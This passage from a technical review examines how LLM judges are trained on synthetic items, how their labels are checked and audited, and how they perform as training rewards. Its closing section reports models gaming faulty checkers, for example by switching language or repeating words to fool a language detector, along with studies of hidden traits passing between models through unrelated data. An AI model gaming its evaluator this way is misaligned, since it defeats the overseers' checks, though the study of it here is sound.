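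The effect is probably weaker for judges that compare final answers. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics problems. Rewriting the responses to remove their style also cut one pair's score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and a judge that compares only final answers should be unaffected by most stylistic differences.

A shared base model may be a greater concern than a shared generator. Feng and colleagues built their tool-using judge from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, then used the judge to train that same starting model. If the judge favours responses from its own model family, that bias would affect the rewards. Neither they nor Liu and colleagues break down the judge's errors by the model that wrote each response, though both recorded that information. Comparing false-positive rates on responses from related and unrelated models would be an easy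 check.

Wei and colleagues suspect the same bias in GPT models that judged which of two Airbnb listings better matched a GPT-written query. The models agreed with the intended answer 99% of the time, and people did so 92% of the time. But people could also answer "unclear", which they did in 3.7% of cases. Excluding those cases raises their agreement to about 96% and roughly halves the gap. The rest could reflect self-preference, or the models may have been better at comparing long lists of amenities. Ospanov and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote their synthetic proofs, out of the evaluation as a precaution.

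Using several generators should help with this bias. When Li and colleagues mixed one generator's responses with human writing or other models' responses, leakage fell roughly in line with that generator's share of the data. They also tried to correct a biased GPT-4 judge directly, measuring how much more often it wrongly preferred a related model's response than another model's. Changing the judge's prompt left this difference almost unchanged, at 18.3 points compared with 17.8, but adjusting its scores using a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

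### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Generated data can sometimes transmit a trait unrelated to their content, an effect called subliminal learning. None of the experiments described here trained a judge on items written from its past grading mistakes, so they are analogies too.

In the original experiment, as Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue lists of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers sometimes began to name the cat as its favourite animal. The effect required the student and teacher to share a base model, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026). The judges in CompassVerifier and CoSineVerifier have different base models from their generators, so neither should be affected.

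Later work suggests the protection is incomplete. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites Aden-Ali and colleagues' finding that ordinary language, unlike lists of numbers, can carry a trait between models with different architectures. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes their method, which selects existing data instead of writing new text. It starts from pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, and keeps the pairs where a biasing instruction most strengthens the teacher's preference for the chosen response. The selected pairs look unrelated to the instruction, but training on them produces the instructed behaviour, even in different student models. The hard-item filter also uses a model to select training data, though without a biasing instruction.

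Labels may also carry traits from one model to another. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that biased judges passed traits to neutral student models through preference labels alone. CoSineVerifier's judges trained on labels that came partly from closely related models. If these judges did pick up hidden traits, the real items may have been a more likely source than the synthetic ones.

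Reading the items may not reveal these biases. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher model with a strong preference for a particular animal paraphrased unrelated text. Student models trained on the paraphrases became up to 19 percentage points more likely to prefer that animal, even when the text expressed dislike of the animal. Paraphrasing by language models is already used in training judges: Liu and colleagues used it on CompassVerifier's grading prompts.

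Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training with Qwen's default prompt, it mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when the researchers used the same prompt again, but in only 12.9% when they used none.

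Liu and colleagues trained all of CompassVerifier's weights, so on this evidence it is at low risk. The dependence on the prompt protects judges less, because developers often run them with the same prompt they used in training.

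## Checking the items before training

Anyone who works through a mislabelled item can find the mistake, whereas a hidden bias may not show in any single item. The two fullest published methods include little checking of the items most likely to need it. Liu and colleagues checked the 18,118 formula variants in CompassVerifier's training set, but they describe no check of the 24,294 items that DeepSeek-V3 wrote from error templates. The loop that Feng and colleagues used to write CoSineVerifier's hard items has no step for checking o3's verdicts. In an earlier training stage, they kept only examples that ended in the correct verdict. If "correct" meant the verdict o3 had declared, this may have accidentally removed some wrong labels, along with some correctly labelled items that were hard.

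Other projects have checked generated data more carefully, though mostly the data was not for training judges. Their checks range from computing the answer with a program to having a model review its own output.

### Computing the answer

The most reliable check is a program that computes the answer independently. Liu and colleagues ran every formula variant through a symbolic algebra engine. Experts also reviewed a subset, partly to see whether the variants looked natural. Liu and colleagues don't say how large that subset was or how many variants failed.

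An algebra engine could also check a label of "incorrect" by confirming that the response and the reference answer differ. But it can't determine whether the question requires an answer in a particular form, parse a response written in words, or detect that a question makes no sense.

In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the idea from single formulas to whole problems, to make new versions of mathematics benchmarks that models might have memorised. GPT-5 turned each existing problem into a question template with gaps, a program that picks values for the gaps, and a program that computes the answer. For a problem in which Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 away, the template would have n apples and k given away, the first program would pick a k smaller than n, and the second would compute n − k.

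Cheng and colleagues ran each new program on the original problem's values and used it only if it returned the known answer. The program could then label any number of new items at almost no cost. Building the programs cost about $100 in total for 1,319 problems from GSM8K and about $11 per problem for AIME, a much harder school competition. Six auditors with doctorates then solved a sample of the competition-level items without seeing the code and accepted all 209 new ones.

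The results were worse when GPT-5 changed the calculation itself to make a problem harder, because there was no known answer to test the new program against. Auditors at first accepted only 1,733 of 2,299 such items, or 75.4%. All the programs had run without trouble, so the fact that a program runs is poor evidence that it computes the right thing. Some programs mishandled a boundary, such as the point where an answer stops being a whole number. Some questions had two possible readings, and the program computed the answer to only one. Other items had the right answer, but the chosen values made the problem trivial.

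A correctly labeled item can still be too trivial to be useful. Suppose a team wants an item about whether an interval includes its endpoints. The reference answer is [−2, 2], and the generator writes the response (−2, 3). A program would confirm that the response is incorrect. But a judge can reject it because of the 3, without comparing the brackets, so the item doesn't teach it to check whether endpoints are included.

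### A separate model with tools

Forge, the system that writes four types of item around each failure, checks for both problems. Yuan and Qian call an item valid if it is well formed and has the right answer, and faithful if it tests the intended failure in the intended way. Forge keeps only items that are both valid and faithful.

The checker is a separate agent with its own instructions, but it runs on the same model as the generator, GPT-5.5. It receives the new item, the original failure and a record of the generator's tool use, but not the generator's hidden reasoning. It can search Wikipedia itself when the question is factual.

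Yuan and Qian give a full count for four of their eight benchmarks. The generator made 270 attempts, and Forge admitted 234 items. Ten attempts produced nothing usable, and in one case the checker's output was unreadable. The checker rejected the remaining 25 items. Nine failed only on validity, nine on both validity and faithfulness, and seven only on faithfulness. A check of the labels alone would have admitted those last seven.

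The checker rejected 7 of the 29 competition mathematics problems it judged, but only 1 of the 40 app-operation tasks (both rejection counts are calculated by subtraction). The generator could test its own solutions to the app tasks before submitting them, which had probably removed most mistakes already. Neither agent had a benchmark-specific lookup tool for the mathematics problems.

An admission rate doesn't show how many of the admitted items are wrong. Yuan and Qian print some admitted examples but say that these aren't an independent human audit. They instruct the checker to reject an item only for a concrete problem and to accept answers that rest on standard knowledge. If GPT-5.5 is wrong about something, the generator can write the error into an item and the checker can approve it. Yuan and Qian didn't run Forge without the checker, so the checker's share of the gains is unknown.

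A model that tends to agree with whatever it reads will approve almost everything. To guard against this when checking their harder problems, Cheng and colleagues showed GPT-5 each one five times in random order, twice with the program's answer and three times with a slightly altered one. A problem passed if at least four of the five verdicts were right. On 50 problems that people had also judged, this rule accepted one bad problem and rejected three good ones. Requiring all five to be right accepted no bad problems but rejected 14 good ones.

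The same method would work for a judge's training items. A developer could give the checker the original response, then a version with the missing endpoint restored, and keep the item only if the checker's verdict changes.

However, such a test removes hard items along with bad ones. In one set, it rejected 44% of the candidates whose programs had run correctly. Cheng and colleagues tried to make a set of olympiad problems harder, but models averaged 44.6% on the new versions and 31.8% on the originals. They think the loss of hard items is one reason. The most useful items for training a judge are those that are hard for language models to grade, and the checker may reject them because it is a language model too.

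Another option, which takes more compute, is to have one model check the same thing in several ways. In a side study, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-5.2 assess 195 proposed answers to competition problems, of which 137 were wrong. A single judge accepted about 25 of the wrong answers per run. The study also had five copies debate each answer for up to five rounds, each with different instructions, such as solving the problem independently or testing boundary cases. They accepted only three wrong answers, but still rejected 21 of the 58 right ones, compared with about 28 for the single judge.

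The debate took up to 25 model calls per answer, so the extra computation may account for much of the gain. But the result suggests that copies of one model won't necessarily repeat the same mistake if each has to do some new work.

### A model that criticises its own work

TROJAN, the system that plants errors in olympiad proofs, uses the same model to write and check each proof. Ospanov and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a correct proof, its marking scheme and a target score for each criterion. The model rewrote the proof with errors meant to bring each criterion to exactly its target score. It then criticised the result under a separate prompt and revised it. The critique and revision repeated until the proof passed a set number of critiques in a row or the process reached a maximum number of rounds.

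To choose these two numbers, the team had experts grade ten proofs under each of 13 settings. The best setting required two acceptances in a row and allowed at most five rounds. It gave a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.88 between intended and expert scores, compared with 0.58 for a single round. No setting with seven or nine rounds got above 0.74.

Ten proofs are very few for choosing between settings. The published root-mean-square errors imply that the squared errors summed to 5 under the winning setting and 8 under the runner-up. Three more one-point errors under the winning setting would have tied the two settings.

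A larger audit gave a lower figure, as expected after picking the best of 13. Two experts graded each of 50 proofs, and agreement with the intended scores was 0.78. The intended score matched exactly for 67% of the proofs and was within one point for 83%. Exact agreement is a strict standard here, because the experts matched each other exactly only 51% of the time. But the experts were never more than one point apart, so the 10% of intended scores that were more than two points off look like real labelling errors.

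The audit's error figures are also inconsistent. Given these percentages, the reported average error of 0.77 points implies a root-mean-square error of at least 1.5, but Ospanov and colleagues report 1.20.

Self-critique is easy to add to any generator, and several rounds seem to have worked better than one here. It is still the weakest of these checks, because a model reviewing its own items can catch slips but is unlikely to catch errors that come from its own misunderstanding.

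### How many wrong labels a second checker removes

The value of a checker depends on two rates. Let w be the share of items with wrong labels before the check. Let f be the share of wrong labels that the checker accepts, and k the share of right labels that it accepts. Among the items that pass, the share with wrong labels is:

wf / (wf + (1 − w)k)

In the earlier example, the hard-item filter kept 1,400 of 10,000 items and raised the share of wrong labels from 5% to 32%. The table shows what remains of those 1,400 after different checkers have gone through them.

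| Checker | Wrong labels left | Right labels left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| Right 90% of the time, with independent errors | 45 | 855 | 5% |
| Accepts 60% of wrong labels and 90% of right ones | 270 | 855 | 24% |
| Accepts 60% of wrong labels and 60% of right ones | 270 | 570 | 32% |

An independent checker solves most of the problem. In the third row, the checker shares many of the generator's errors, so it approves most of the wrong labels those errors produced. This checker would probably look nearly as good as the independent one on a random sample of items, because most of the labels there are right.

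In the last row, the checker also resembles the judge in training. The judge got all 950 correctly labelled items wrong, so a similar model will get many of them wrong too. The checker then throws out 40% of these useful items, and the share of wrong labels doesn't change.

A checker should come from a different model family than both the generator and the judge, so that it is less likely to share their errors. This protection is only partial, because Kohli found that models from different families also share errors.

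The same items remain whether they are checked before or after the hard-item filter, but checking them afterwards takes 1,400 checks instead of 10,000. In a loop like CoSineVerifier's, the check has to happen before the failures go back to the generator as examples.

### Human review

People can catch mistakes that every model in a pipeline shares, but they can review far fewer items than models can. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that writes test items for judges and includes human review as an optional step. A language model rewrites existing responses, for instance to reverse the correct verdict or change only the layout. A second model can then check that each new response deserves its intended label, and a reviewer can accept, edit or reject each item.

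Dev and colleagues tried four benchmarks, and the items needed no edits on three of them. The fourth contains records of AI agents that receive harmful requests. Reviewers had to edit 14 of the 16 records that GPT-4o was meant to make worse, but only 2 of the 16 it was meant to improve. Dev and colleagues mainly blame GPT-4o's safety guardrails.

A reviewer can also approve an item whose label is wrong. On FORTRESS, one of the three benchmarks that needed no edits, the model rewrote ten responses to reverse the correct verdict. Four judges agreed with the new verdict 50% of the time on average, no better than guessing. Dev and colleagues treat this as a weakness in the judges, but some of the rewritten responses may not have deserved the opposite verdict, and a reviewer who already knows the intended label can easily miss that.

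The auditors in *VeRA* avoided this problem by solving each problem before comparing answers. Reviewers of a judge's training items can do the same by writing down their own verdict before they see the label. A second reviewer helps in disputed cases. If the two can't agree, the item probably has no clear verdict and is unsuitable for training.

### How many items to audit

Few teams can review thousands of items by hand, so the main use of human review is to estimate how many errors the other checks have missed. If reviewers find no errors in n randomly chosen items, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is roughly 3/n. If they do find errors, the result is a range:

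| Items reviewed | Errors found | Error rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | below 5.8% |
| 209 | 0 | below 1.4% |
| 300 | 0 | below 1.0% |
| 50 | 5 | about 4% to 21% |
| 200 | 20 | about 7% to 15% |

Reviewing fifty items is enough to discover that a third of the labels are wrong, but not to distinguish a fairly clean set from one in which a fifth of the labels are wrong. Reviewing four times as many items roughly halves the uncertainty range for the error rate.

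These figures assume that errors are independent, which is rarely true of generated items because items from the same program share any mistake in that program. Cheng and colleagues therefore also calculated the bound counting each of their 149 problem families once, which raised it from 1.4% to 2.0%.

For the same reason, reviewers should sample from every category or template instead of from the whole set at random. Suppose that one of CompassVerifier's 34 templates always produced the wrong verdict, so that about 3% of the items were mislabelled. A random sample of 50 items would miss that template 22% of the time. Otherwise, it would usually include only one or two of the template's items, which would look like scattered mistakes. Reviewing two items from each template, 68 in all, would reveal the fault.

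A template that is wrong only half the time is harder to catch. Reviewers who check two of its items will miss the problem in a quarter of cases, but only 3% of the time if they check five. To estimate the overall error rate from such a sample, reviewers have to weight each category's error rate by its number of items. Otherwise a small category with a high error rate counts for too much.

The sample should also come from the items that will go into training. In the example above, an audit before the hard-item filter would find about 5% of labels wrong, but 32% of the labels in the training set are wrong.

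Cheng and colleagues' results show a milder version of this effect. For three sets of problems, they had GPT-5 pick the hardest of up to five candidates. Auditors initially rejected 35% of the problems chosen this way (57 of 164), compared with 28% of the candidates in ordinary pools for the same three sets. GPT-5 only ranked these problems by difficulty. A filter that requires a disagreement with the label should favour bad items much more strongly.

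### Repairing or discarding bad items

An audit is more useful if reviewers record what went wrong. Because each item in *VeRA* comes from a known program and template, Cheng and colleagues could correct the source of an error, for example by fixing the code or rewording an ambiguous question. Of the 566 hardened items that auditors first rejected, 454 passed after repair, which raised the usable share from 75.4% to 95.1%. A judge's templates would allow the same kind of repair, but o3's items for CoSineVerifier have no explanation of the verdict to correct.

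Checking doesn't always lead to a better model. Lee and colleagues (2024) generated examples that raised accuracy even though some contained errors. If wrong labels are rare and random, removing the mislabeled items may bring no measurable gain. An overly strict checker can do harm by also removing hard items.

In contrast to the earlier work, Li and colleagues and *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* later found clear gains from training on repaired or checked items. Both studied models that answer questions rather than judges, and Liu and colleagues didn't compare checked with unchecked items for their judge. But a judge's hard items resemble the items in these later studies more than those in the earlier work, since wrong labels are likely to be common among them and to follow a pattern.

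### Duplicates and overlap with test sets

Items with correct labels can still make a poor training set if many are nearly the same. Forge's checker rejects an item that copies or paraphrases the failure it was based on. But it compares the item only with that failure, so it can't detect when two new items repeat each other.

A common remedy is to measure text similarity and drop the closest matches, as Liu and colleagues did for wrong responses in their test set. With a judge's training items, this could remove contrasts that the judge needs. For example, the responses [−2, 2] and [−2, 2) differ by one character but call for opposite verdicts. It is safer to compare each item only with others that have the same verdict.

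Overlap with a test set makes the trained model look better than it is. Cheng and colleagues found that sixteen models averaged 84.5% on problems from AIME 2024, but only 70.3% on new versions of them. Rewriting a similarly difficult set that had circulated much less hardly changed the scores, so the drop was probably due to familiarity with the original problems, not the rewriting itself.

Liu and colleagues say that CompassVerifier's training and test sets don't overlap, but don't explain how they checked. Yuan and Qian had GPT-5.5 check every generated item for paraphrases of questions in their validation and test sets, then inspected a random 10% of the items by hand. They found no matches with either method. Their main experiment allowed at most 670 attempts at writing an item, so they inspected at most 67 by hand. The manual inspection alone can't rule out an overlap of about 4%.

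Both teams looked for repeated questions, but training and test items can also share a template or an error category. Cheng and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what a test should measure. Holding back some items from each problem family tests whether a model can handle new examples of a familiar kind, while holding back whole families tests whether it can handle a kind it wasn't trained on.

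CompassVerifier's benchmark is closer to the first kind of test. Its 2,817 cases come from the same annotated pool as the error patterns used to create the synthetic items. Even if the benchmark and the synthetic items share no questions, the judge was trained on many of the same kinds of mistake.

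## Testing whether the trained judge has improved

A judge may learn nothing new from synthetic items, even if they have been carefully checked. To find out, developers have to train one judge with the items and another without them, then compare the two on real responses. Synthetic items helped in most published comparisons, but none of the comparisons that used judges shows how much of the gain came from targeting past mistakes.

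### CompassVerifier with and without synthetic items

Liu and colleagues trained a version of CompassVerifier with seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on each of four training sets. They tested each resulting model on their own benchmark of 2,817 real responses with human verdicts.

| Training set | Items | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base items only | 54,420 | 84.0% | 79.8 |
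| Base and error-template items | 78,714 | 86.4% | 82.0 |
| Base and formula variants | 72,538 | 86.7% | 82.8 |
| All three | 96,832 | 87.5% | 83.4 |

F1 combines the share of accepted responses that are right with the share of right responses that the judge accepts. A judge that rejected everything would be about 61% accurate on this benchmark but have an F1 of zero.

Most of the improvement came from the base items. Qwen2.5-7B, the model that became this judge, scored 57.9% before training. The base items added 26.1 points, and the two kinds of synthetic items together added 3.5. The gain from the base items is probably inflated, because the benchmark consists largely of cases on which Qwen2.5 models had disagreed with one another, which lowers the starting score.

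Some of the 2.4-point gain from the error templates may come from more training. Each judge made one pass through its training set in batches of 32, so the judge with error-template items received about 2,460 updates and the base judge about 1,700. Liu and colleagues didn't train a judge on 24,294 extra untargeted items, which would have separated the effect of the templates from the effect of more training.

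The formula variants are the closest thing to such a control. They restate correct answers in other notation and don't depend on the list of error patterns, yet training on them improved the judge slightly more, with a quarter fewer items. Judges are known to struggle with formulas, so the comparison isn't neutral, but it suggests that a gain of this size doesn't require a list of past mistakes.

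The gains from the two kinds of synthetic items, formula variants and error templates, also seem to overlap. The separate gains sum to 5.1 points, but training on both kinds together gains only 3.5. Liu and colleagues call the combination synergistic, though a synergy should exceed the sum. Adding the error templates improves a judge already trained on the formula variants by 0.8 points.

The 2.4-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Both judges grade the same cases, so the uncertainty depends on the share of cases, d, that exactly one of them gets right. With n cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(d/n). If d is 10%, the margin is 1.2 points. It would be about 1.9 points even if the two judges' errors were unrelated, which is implausible because they share a starting model and base items. The extra 0.8 points could easily be due to chance. These margins leave out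 variation between training runs, which the results don't show because they give one figure per training set.

Each accuracy figure is the average of the accuracies in four subject areas, weighted equally, so one science case counts about three times as much as one general reasoning case. The judge's final accuracy is 87.5% by this measure, but it graded about 86.7% of all cases correctly.

### Whether the gain is where the items aimed

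A training item written to target one grading mistake should help most with that mistake. Liu and colleagues report only overall accuracy and F1 for the four training sets, so readers can't check this for any of the 35 error patterns. The correct verdict is "invalid" for seven of the patterns, but the overall figures count "invalid" and "incorrect" as the same verdict, so they don't show whether a judge got better at telling the two apart.

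The paper breaks down results for the finished judge, CompassVerifier, by type of answer. It was 71.1% accurate on the 343 formula cases, its lowest accuracy for any type, despite training on 18,118 formula variants. A Tencent judge of the same size scored 69.8%. CompassVerifier's lead is much clearer in F1, at 61.2 against 40.2, so it seems to accept far more of the correct formulas but also more of the incorrect ones. Without the same breakdown for the base judge, it is hard to say how much the variants helped.

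The benchmark favours the error templates because both came from the same annotated cases. The judge really does get better on this benchmark, but its score is weaker evidence of how it would do on a different one.

VerifyBench-Hard is a better test because another team compiled it. The finished seven-billion-parameter judge scored 88.1% on it, ahead of 83.2% for the eight-billion-parameter version of xVerify. But Liu and colleagues didn't use this benchmark to test a judge trained without the synthetic items, so the lead could come entirely from training on the base items.

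Small differences between scores from separate teams' tests mean little. When Feng and colleagues ran the same CompassVerifier judge on VerifyBench-Hard, it scored 85.2%, 2.9 points lower than in another team's test. This gap is larger than the whole gain from the error templates, and presumably came from differences in prompts or other settings. Comparing two judges therefore requires running both under the same conditions.

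### CoSineVerifier with parts removed

Feng and colleagues ran an ablation, removing parts of CoSineVerifier's training one at a time. The small version that gives a verdict without reasoning became less accurate without the synthetic items for the ten rarer error categories. On two of the main benchmarks, removing the majority-vote data lowered accuracy more than any other removal. This again suggests that real cases matter more than synthetic ones.

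Training-set size is less of a problem here, because removing these items shrank the set by under 3% if there were 2,000 of them, or by 14% if there were 10,000.

Removing the synthetic items also lowered the tool-using version's accuracy. Feng and colleagues attribute the drop to rare, difficult cases that benchmarks often contain, such as truncated responses, repeated self-corrections and meaningless repetition. This explanation is doubtful because truncated and repetitive responses together made up only 0.098% of the disputed cases they counted. At that rate, a benchmark of 1,000 cases would contain about one. Unless the benchmarks contain far more of these responses, most of the drop must have come from other cases. The synthetic items may have improved grading in general, which would be useful but isn't what Feng and colleagues intended.

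In the same study, the judge's accuracy on cases where it used a tool rose from 76.9% before reinforcement learning to 90.0% after. All the items in that stage were synthetic, but real items might have worked as well, so the increase doesn't isolate the effect of using synthetic ones.

The two percentages may also describe different cases. The bonus for using a tool created an incentive to use tools on easy cases. Suppose the judge first used a tool on 100 hard cases and got 77 right. If it later also used one on 130 easy cases and got them all right, its accuracy on cases where it used a tool would rise from 77% to 90% (207 out of 230) with no improvement on the hard cases. Testing the judge on the same fixed set of cases before and after training would rule this out.

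### Evidence from Forge and TROJAN

Unlike CompassVerifier's evaluation, Forge's includes a control that uses synthetic examples based on randomly chosen training examples. These lowered the average score over eight benchmarks by 1.8 points, while the final version with targeted examples scored 9.8 points higher than the one with random examples.

The random examples may not have done harm. If each benchmark has about 100 test questions, the margin of error for a difference between two averages is three to five points, depending on how often the versions fail on the same questions. The 1.8-point drop is well within that margin, but the 9.8-point gap between the version trained on random examples and the final version is well outside it, so targeting probably helped. Yuan and Qian don't say in their account of this comparison whether the two versions received the same number of examples, and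 they say future work should separate the effects of dataset size and selection.

When models were retrained on Forge's examples, both versions received the same number of updates, so the gains of 8, 4 and 8 points can't come from longer training. They could still come from greater variety. The examples also helped three other methods of revising instructions on the same three tasks. All twelve comparisons favoured the added examples, but they are far from independent because they share three test sets and three collections of examples.

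Unlike Forge's examples, TROJAN's synthetic flawed proofs were used to train judges. After training, both of Ospanov and colleagues' judges agreed better with the reference grades when given a reference solution and marking scheme. Without these, their agreement stayed close to chance.

Kappa rises when a judge learns to tell good proofs from bad ones, but also when it stops grading everything too high. The quadratic weighted version can be written as:

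kappa = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the judge's grades + variance of the reference grades + squared average error)

The published figures allow an estimate of how much each untrained judge would improve if its average error were subtracted from all its grades. With the reference material, the smaller judge's kappa would rise only from 0.02 to about 0.06, so most of its improvement to 0.35 after training must be real skill at comparing a proof with the reference. The larger judge's kappa would rise from 0.36 to about 0.43, so subtraction alone would provide most of the improvement that training gave it, to 0.47. These estimates ignore the limits of the grading scale at 0 and 7.

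The test proofs are also close to the training data. The caption to these results describes them as synthetic, while the discussion refers to agreement with human grading. If they were synthetic, the same generator produced the mistakes in both the training and test proofs. If they were the 48 human-graded proofs, all six of the underlying problems also appeared in training.

The judge is more likely to have gained an advantage from familiarity with the errors than from memorising the solutions to those six problems. People planted the mistakes in the human-graded proofs by working through the marking schemes, and TROJAN used the same schemes and an example of such a proof. Memorised solutions would have helped most when the judge had no reference solution, but its agreement hardly changed in that case.

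Retraining should also be compared with ways to improve a judge that require no training. Ospanov and colleagues built MABGrader, which has a model write an argument for each possible grade from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly rate the arguments, with more computation going to promising grades. On the human-graded proofs, it raised the larger model's kappa to 0.57, from 0.30 for a majority vote of 16 attempts. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison with the retrained judge's 0.47, but a team that plans to generate thousands of items should first test how much a better grading procedure improves its judge.

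### Why ordinary test sets miss the rarest mistakes

Feng and colleagues' figures show that the rarest error categories would seldom come up in an ordinary test. The table gives the expected number of disputed cases in 1,000 randomly chosen responses and in 1,000 responses on which the models had already disagreed.

| Category | In 1,000 ordinary responses | In 1,000 disputed responses |
|---|---|---|
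| Extraneous content | 0.38 | 6.8 |
| Self-correction failure | 0.16 | 2.9 |
| Truncated response | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Garbled output | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| Meaningless repetition | 0.007 | 0.1 |
| All ten rarer categories | 8.6 | 154 |

An ordinary test of 1,000 responses has a 92% chance of containing no disputed case from the three rarest categories. A judge that went from always wrong to always right on these cases would almost certainly get the same score. Even raising accuracy from 50% to 100% across all ten rarer categories would add only about 0.4 points to the overall score.

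A set of disputed cases is more informative, but still has too few examples of any one rare category. Of the ten categories, only defective questions and reference answers would probably supply more than 30 cases. To test the others, developers have to search for real cases. Simple scripts can find responses that hit the length limit or repeat the same passage, and a language model can search for the subtler kinds before people label them. Developers can't estimate overall accuracy from a score on such a collection unless they weight the categories by how often they occur.

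### How to set up a fair comparison

The test cases should come from data that nobody uses to find mistakes. Before looking for errors, developers can split the real responses by question, using one part for the categories and seed mistakes and the other for the test. It also helps to leave a few categories out of the synthetic training. If accuracy rises just as much on those, the synthetic problems improve the judge in general, and targeting its past mistakes adds little.

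At least four training sets are needed to tell the explanations apart:

| Training set | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|
| Real items | the starting point for the other three |
| Real items plus n targeted synthetic items | the full effect of the method |
| Real items plus n synthetic items written from random real cases | targeting from extra synthetic data |
| Real items plus n further real items | synthetic data from extra data of any kind |

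All four judges should receive the same number of training updates, so the first one sees some items more than once. The two synthetic sets should have the same generator, checks and balance of verdicts. If the balance differed, a targeted set with mostly "incorrect" verdicts could look better just because the test also contains mostly wrong responses.

Each category then needs perhaps 100 real test cases, plus similar cases that call for the opposite verdict. Without those opposite cases, a judge that rejected every response that revises its answer would score 100% on CoSineVerifier's "self-correction failure" category. False positives and false negatives should be reported separately for the same reason.

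Suppose the old judge is right on 60 of 100 cases in a category and the new one is right on 75 of the same 100, having fixed 20 mistakes and introduced five. The best estimate of the gain is 15 points, with a 95% range of about 6 to 24 points. If the two judges were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur about 0.4% of the time. The totals of 60 and 75 alone would give a much less precise answer, so each verdict is worth recording.

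If a team tests 15 categories at the usual 5% level, there is a 54% probability that at least one will show a "significant" change by chance alone. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by 15, which lowers the threshold to 0.33%. The example above would narrowly miss that threshold. A team that cares most about two or three categories should therefore name them before it sees the results.

The new judge also shouldn't get worse at anything else. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), a study of programming tasks, shows how to test for this. Zhang fixed a margin of 1.5 points before running the experiment, then checked whether the data could rule out a loss that large. Ruling out such a loss is stronger evidence than failing to find a significant one, because a small test will often miss a real loss.

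A test on 2,000 ordinary responses might be enough to check whether training has made a judge less accurate. If the judge's grades before and after training differ on 3% of them, and training fixes as many mistakes as it introduces, a developer can be 95% confident that accuracy fell by no more than about 0.6 percentage points. Zhang trained five models under each condition, with different random starting points, and treated each run as one observation. Without repeated runs, a developer could credit the training set for a lucky result.

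### Using the judge as a reward

For many developers, the most important test of a judge is whether it trains better models. Liu and colleagues trained the same starting model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on the same mathematics problems, using a different judge to supply the reward in each run. They removed problems with whole-number answers, which are the easiest to check. AIME is a school competition with 30 problems a year, and the scores below are averages over 32 attempts at each problem.

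| Source of the reward | Accuracy on the team's grading benchmark | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 2.7% | 1.8% | 34.1% |
| Math-Verify, a rule-based checker | | 8.9% | 7.2% | 63.1% |
| Tencent's seven-billion-parameter judge | 78.5% | 17.4% | 16.2% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.3% | 19.8% | 16.6% | 81.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.8% | 19.6% | 15.4% | 81.6% |
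| CompassVerifier-7B | 87.5% | 21.2% | 17.3% | 82.2% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 90.8% | 21.2% | 17.2% | 83.3% |

All the language-model judges worked far better as rewards than the rules did. Among the judges, though, accuracy on the grading benchmark is a poor predictor of how well the trained model performs. CompassVerifier-7B beats Qwen2.5-32B by almost 24 points on the benchmark, but the models trained with them differ by only 0.6 to 1.9 points. Tencent's judge is more accurate than either general Qwen model, but the model trained with it was weaker on two of the three tests. The benchmark consists of unusually difficult cases, and most responses in training are probably much easier to grade.

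None of these runs used a CompassVerifier judge trained without synthetic items, so we can't tell from the table what the items contributed. If a judge that scores 24 points higher on the benchmark improves the trained model by only one or two points, the 2.4 points from the error templates might make no visible difference to the model. On AIME 2024, the gap of 1.4 points between CompassVerifier-7B and Qwen3-14B is about 13 of 960 attempts. Attempts at the same problem also tend to succeed or fail together, so the test is less precise than it would be with 960 independent attempts.

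Feng and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a stronger starting model and 42,000 competition problems. CoSineVerifier led the alternatives by 1.7 to 6.6 points on AIME 2024 and by 1.8 to 6.0 on AIME 2025. Again, they compared it only with other checkers and judges. Its advantage could come from the Python interpreter, the real training cases or the synthetic items, and finding out would require another run without the synthetic items.

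### Systematic errors can stop learning or reverse it

A judge's accuracy may be a poor guide to its quality as a reward, because a model in training changes its responses to suit the judge. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this by adding faults to a perfect checker. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With the perfect checker, both models rose from about 20% to 90% accuracy.

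Earlier studies had mostly modelled a judge's errors as random flips of the reward. One theoretical analysis that Egashira and colleagues cite concluded that a model can still learn perfectly if the judge accepts right responses more often than wrong ones. Even a judge that accepts a third of wrong responses could easily meet that condition. Consistent with this, random errors slowed learning in Egashira and colleagues' own runs but left final performance about the same.

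Systematic errors depend on something in the question or response, so a model can learn to trigger or avoid them. The results varied widely:

| Fault in the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Rejects right answers in a common mathematical format | delay |
| Rejects right answers in English | longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers within a set distance of the right one | stalls below full accuracy |
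| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | stalls below full accuracy |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | collapses to almost zero |

False negatives did surprisingly little harm. The checker that rejected English initially rejected almost every right answer, but Qwen switched to Chinese and kept learning. OLMo repeated English words in a way that made the language-identification program misidentify the language. A model can recover like this only if some right answers still earn a reward, so it learns nothing about a subject in which the judge rejects every response.

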